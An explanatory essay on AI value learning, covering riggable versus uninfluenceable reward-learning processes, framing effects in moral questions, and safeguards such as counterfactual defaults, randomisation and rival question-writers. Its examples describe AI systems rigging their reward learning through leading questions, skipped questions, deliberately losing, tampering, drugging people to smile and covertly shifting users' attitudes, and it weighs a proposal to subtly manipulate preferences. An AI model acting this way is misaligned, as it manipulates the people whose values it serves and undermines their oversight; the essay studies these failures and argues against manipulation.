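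Armstrong and colleagues study an AI that tries to score well while it is still learning its reward function, the rule that scores its results. A history h is the full record of what the AI did and observed, including people's answers. Given a completed history, a learning process assigns each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h).

A process is **unriggable** if the AI can't shift what it expects to learn. At every point, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the AI might end up with must be the same whatever it plans to do next. Similarly, an honest observer who expects some evidence to make them more confident should be more confident already.

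A process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts the AI can't change. These facts make up the environment, μ, which includes how each person would respond to each question. The AI uses the history to work out which environment it is in, and the environment fixes the probability of each reward function:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum covers every environment the AI considers possible.

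Suppose an AI can ask someone only one version of the disease problem, about lives saved or about deaths, and treats the answer as what that person values. The table shows three sets of beliefs the AI might have about the person before asking. The riggable column uses Tversky and Kahneman's percentages and assumes that nobody switches in the opposite direction to the usual framing effect.

| | Riggable | Unriggable but influenceable | Uninfluenceable |
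|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the sure option under both wordings | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Sure option under "saved", gamble under "die" | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Gamble under "saved", sure option under "die" | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Would gamble under both wordings | 28% | 25% | 50% |
| **Chance of learning "sure option" by asking about lives saved** | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance of learning "sure option" by asking about deaths** | 22% | 50% | 50% |

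Suppose the AI scores 10 points if the person turns out to prefer the gamble, but only 1 if they prefer the sure option. In the riggable case, its expected score is 0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 1 = 8.0 points if it asks about deaths and 3.5 if it asks about lives saved, so it will ask about deaths.

In the unriggable but influenceable case, both questions have the same expected score, although the wording would still decide the answer for half of the people who fit this description. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this equality depends on the AI not knowing which way a particular person leans. If the AI finds the person's diary and learns that talk of deaths makes them gamble, it will again have a reason to prefer one wording. In the uninfluenceable case, the two answers always agree, so the diary wouldn't affect which question the AI asks.

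An unriggable process can also go wrong without any new information. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI earns a reward if it wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

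Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, though the counterpart may need a different set of environments. In the example, it would be as if the answer had been decided beforehand and the person gave it whichever question the AI asked.

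A riggable process can lead an agent to do odder things than ask leading questions. In the researchers' simulations, an agent could ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and a banker's rewards were easier to get. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it went to ask the mother, even though it already knew her answer and the detour lowered its score under either goal. When it knew that both would say "doctor", it asked neither and went straight for the banker's rewards. An AI with similar incentives might skip moral questions whose likely answers would lower its reward, and checking the wording of the questions it did ask would not reveal this.

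### What a person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward function depend on what would have happened if the AI had behaved in a way the designers chose beforehand. In their example, an AI that must maximise the reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but one that must maximise whatever function will be there in an hour can write its own. They would instead have the AI maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still tamper with the envelope, but it can't learn from its own note what people would have written.

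In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the AI serves the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. For the disease problem, the default could be to ask about lives saved. The AI could still ask about deaths, but it would treat the answer only as evidence of what the person would have said about lives saved. With the beliefs in the riggable column, someone who chooses the gamble when asked about deaths has a 64% chance (50 out of 78) of being a person who would have chosen the sure option under the default wording. Someone who chooses the sure option would certainly have chosen it under the default too. The average is

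0.78 × 0.64 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.72

which is the same as if the AI had asked about lives saved. It can no longer gain by choosing the wording.

This remedy is one of several techniques that let an AI's reward depend on an event without giving the AI a motive to change how likely the event is. Armstrong and O’Rourke (2017) describe others in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*.

A rule for learning values can easily look careful and still let an AI rig the result. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, its learning process is proper, though it may learn the wrong thing. If it first works out which guard is honest and then accepts that guard's answer, it can manipulate the process. Once it is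 nearly sure that the honest guard will say "cake", it can avoid asking or take control of the guard. A rule telling an AI to find the fairest wording of a moral question before asking it would have the same weakness.

### What removing the motive leaves open

The mathematics doesn't determine which default to choose, because all three of the following processes are uninfluenceable. If the default question is about lives saved, the AI assigns a 72% chance to the person valuing the sure option. If it is about deaths, the chance is 22%. Flipping a coin between the two gives 47%, but that is also a default, with equal weight on each wording. In the simulations, the researchers made the mother's answer the correct one, although nothing in the definitions favours her over the father.

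Designers therefore keep the influence over the question that the AI loses. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use separate variables for the AI's actions and for how an interaction presents information and asks for input. They say designers and institutions control the latter. A carmaker could build an AI with no motive to rig anything and still choose a default question that favors the carmaker. Designers can also slant the default question by accident, as Gaines's extra words may have done, and the AI will then accurately learn how people would answer the slanted question.

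Correcting such a mistake later is awkward. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the AI could influence the people making the changes. They conclude that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including precise definitions of terms such as "asking". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify. Such a compromise seems necessary for moral questions, because researchers often discover a problem with a question's wording only after people have answered it.

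The AI may also have a motive to change people after it has learned their values. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that measures how much a person smiles. If the designers fix this function from the start, the AI can't alter it, but it can still get more reward by drugging the person to make them smile. An AI that can't rig its goal may therefore still manipulate people to achieve it.

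*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with using the preferences people would have had without the AI. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into becoming a poet, after which he will dislike his life. The paper compares eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and finds that each one either leads to influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

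### The short-and-first rule

Armstrong's rule that each question should be short and come first limits how the AI can influence a person, whatever its motive. If we imagine putting each question to someone who hasn't yet answered any others, order effects between the questions disappear by definition, and the question-writer has no order to choose. But a first answer isn't necessarily better than one given after other cases.

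Short questions also rule out long, persuasive conversations, but they can omit information that matters. Describing the disease problem completely takes only a few extra words, so a sensible version of the rule would allow them. Cases that need longer descriptions would force a choice between completeness and brevity.

Wording, answer format and anchors still have an effect under the rule, because they can change even a person's first answer. *One-step hypothetical preferences* mentions that the rule also leaves in place the influence of who asks. A person might answer a friend, a pollster and an AI differently. Armstrong presents the rule as one way to limit the AI's influence and says there may be others.

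The rule is also hard to follow when collecting data. A survey usually asks each person many questions, and only one can come first. Suppose 1,000 people answer 20 questions in random order. Each question will come first for about 50 people, so if opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the first-reaction estimate is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. Getting 1,000 first reactions to every question would take 20,000 people, and the AI would have only one answer from each person to learn from.

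A practical compromise is to use all the answers but record each question's position, then estimate how much later answers differ from first ones. This works for groups if the researchers randomise the order. For an individual, the AI would have to assume that earlier questions affected this person as they affect others, and the evidence on individual differences makes that assumption doubtful.

### Randomising and balancing the questions

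Randomising the order stops a question-writer from picking the order that suits them, provided they can't see the result and randomise again. It doesn't remove the order effect from the average, as the ratings of Switch showed. Its main benefit is revealing which answers depend on order, so an AI can treat those as less certain.

Asking every question in two opposing frames has a similar benefit. If half of the sample reads about lives saved and half about deaths, average support for the sure option is 47%, but the separate figures are more informative. An AI given only the average might treat people as nearly indifferent, when their answers depend heavily on the wording.

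This safeguard depends on who chooses the two frames. Some of the pairs of descriptions that DeKay and Dou tested produced no framing effect, so someone could hide an effect by choosing such a pair. Many moral questions also have no natural pair of opposing descriptions like "saved" and "die". It is hard to say, for example, what the opposing version of the Neanderthal question would be.

Neither method helps with questions that nobody asks. To limit the question-writer's control over which cases are used, designers could define a set of cases in advance and draw from it at random, as the kidney experiments generated patients from a list of features. Someone still has to choose the features, but they can no longer pick individual cases, such as ten variants of Push and none of Switch.

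### Fixing and publishing wordings in advance

If the question-writer has to commit to the wordings, the sample size and the method of analysis before collecting any answers, they can't stop collecting early because the results look good or drop a wording because they dislike its results.

Committing to a wording doesn't prevent question-writers from testing wordings privately first. A writer who tries 100 versions and then commits to the best one keeps the whole 12.5-point gain from the earlier example. The commitment has to cover pilot tests, or the writer has to publish every version they tried. Either rule is harder to enforce on an AI, which can run its pilots on simulated people without contacting anyone.

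Fixing every question in advance also gives up the efficiency of adaptive questioning. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the rule for choosing the next question, and to allow corrections only from people who haven't seen how those corrections would affect the results. An AI could still influence those people, but it would have fewer opportunities than if designers adjusted the questions while watching the answers.

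Publishing the questions lets other people find problems with them, though it doesn't change anyone's answer. Because both wordings were available, Gaines could compare them and suggest that a few added words had weakened the framing effect. If an AI writes a different question for each person, nobody can read them all, so it would have to publish the instructions it follows and a random sample of its questions. If a model predicts people's answers, outsiders also need the exact prompts and the dates they were run, because a model's answers can change within days, as GPT-4o's did.

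### Separate and rival question-writers

Another option is to have the questions written by someone who gains nothing from the answers. This removes the motive to slant the questions more simply than a counterfactual default does, and it fits Kanwal and Tran's distinction between the AI's actions and the design of the interaction. It works only if the writer really has no stake in the answers. A second AI rewarded for making the first one's predictions accurate will learn to choose wordings that produce predictable answers. Independent human writers have their own opinions and may share a slant without knowing it.

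Using rival question-writers makes a shared slant less likely. Suppose two writers who want opposite results each contribute one wording, and the AI averages the answers. If both writers find equally effective wordings, their effects cancel on average. If one writer is an AI that can test 1,000 versions and the other is a person who can test ten, the earlier figures imply an advantage for the AI writer of (16.2 − 7.7) / 2, or about 4 points. That is much less than the 16 points that writer would gain without a rival, but still enough to reverse a close result.

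The dispute over the Moral Machine is a real example of rivals improving a question. Together, the two teams' wordings show a result that neither team's first questionnaire could. With a more explicit description, a majority still supported equal treatment when the question was about gender, but not when it was about lawbreakers.

Rivals are less useful if each person hears from both, because some people may simply follow one side and some the other, as the law students seem to have done when sentencing. It would be better to show each person only one version and compare the groups.

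### Warning people

Telling people that a question may be slanted is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of the bias or its influence. The suggestions had more effect as autocomplete than as text that people only read.

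In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers had expected the early warning to help. Using a writing assistant is a more active task than answering a short question, so the result may not apply to short questions in exactly the same way. But it fits the finding that philosophers who knew about framing research still showed framing effects.

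An AI could instead show people a summary of their values and ask them to approve it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, give a reason to doubt this check. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers from the text. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Training models on the data reduced the distortions people objected to, but also made people less willing to accept the text. Someone might similarly approve a fluent statement of their values that is more extreme than their actual views.

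Respondents cannot tell how they would have answered a question they never saw. A warning about a question's wording can still help the researchers and the AI, who can then collect answers to another wording.

### Moving people towards the synthesised values

All of these safeguards assume that the AI should reflect people's values without changing them. Armstrong suggests a possible exception. He expects that people will almost inevitably reject an AI's account of what they really prefer, because they dislike having values imposed on them. He proposes involving each person in synthesising their values, so that they feel the result is partly theirs. He also suggests that designers who were confident the synthesised values were fairly safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards those values.

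A reader asked why anyone would want this manipulation. Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that the manipulation would compensate for a rebellious impulse that makes the synthesis unstable. The reader suggested letting people rebel and change the synthesis if they want to, since they might learn over time that being capricious doesn't serve them well. People who discovered the manipulation would probably trust the AI less and rebel more.

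Armstrong could answer that people might approve of the change afterwards. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar test as one limit on AI influence, asking whether a person endorses what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. But Carroll and colleagues describe a case that would seem to pass this test. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her instead. In the end she is truly content, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

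The reader's objection also seems right to me because refusals can reveal mistakes in the synthesis. It will contain some, partly because any wording of its questions can influence the answers, and a person's refusal to accept the result is one of the few signs of a mistake that doesn't come from the AI's own model. Some people will refuse out of stubbornness, but an AI that talks people out of refusing will lose the useful refusals too. It would be safer for the AI to record the objection, ask about the disputed value in different words, and let the person keep disagreeing.
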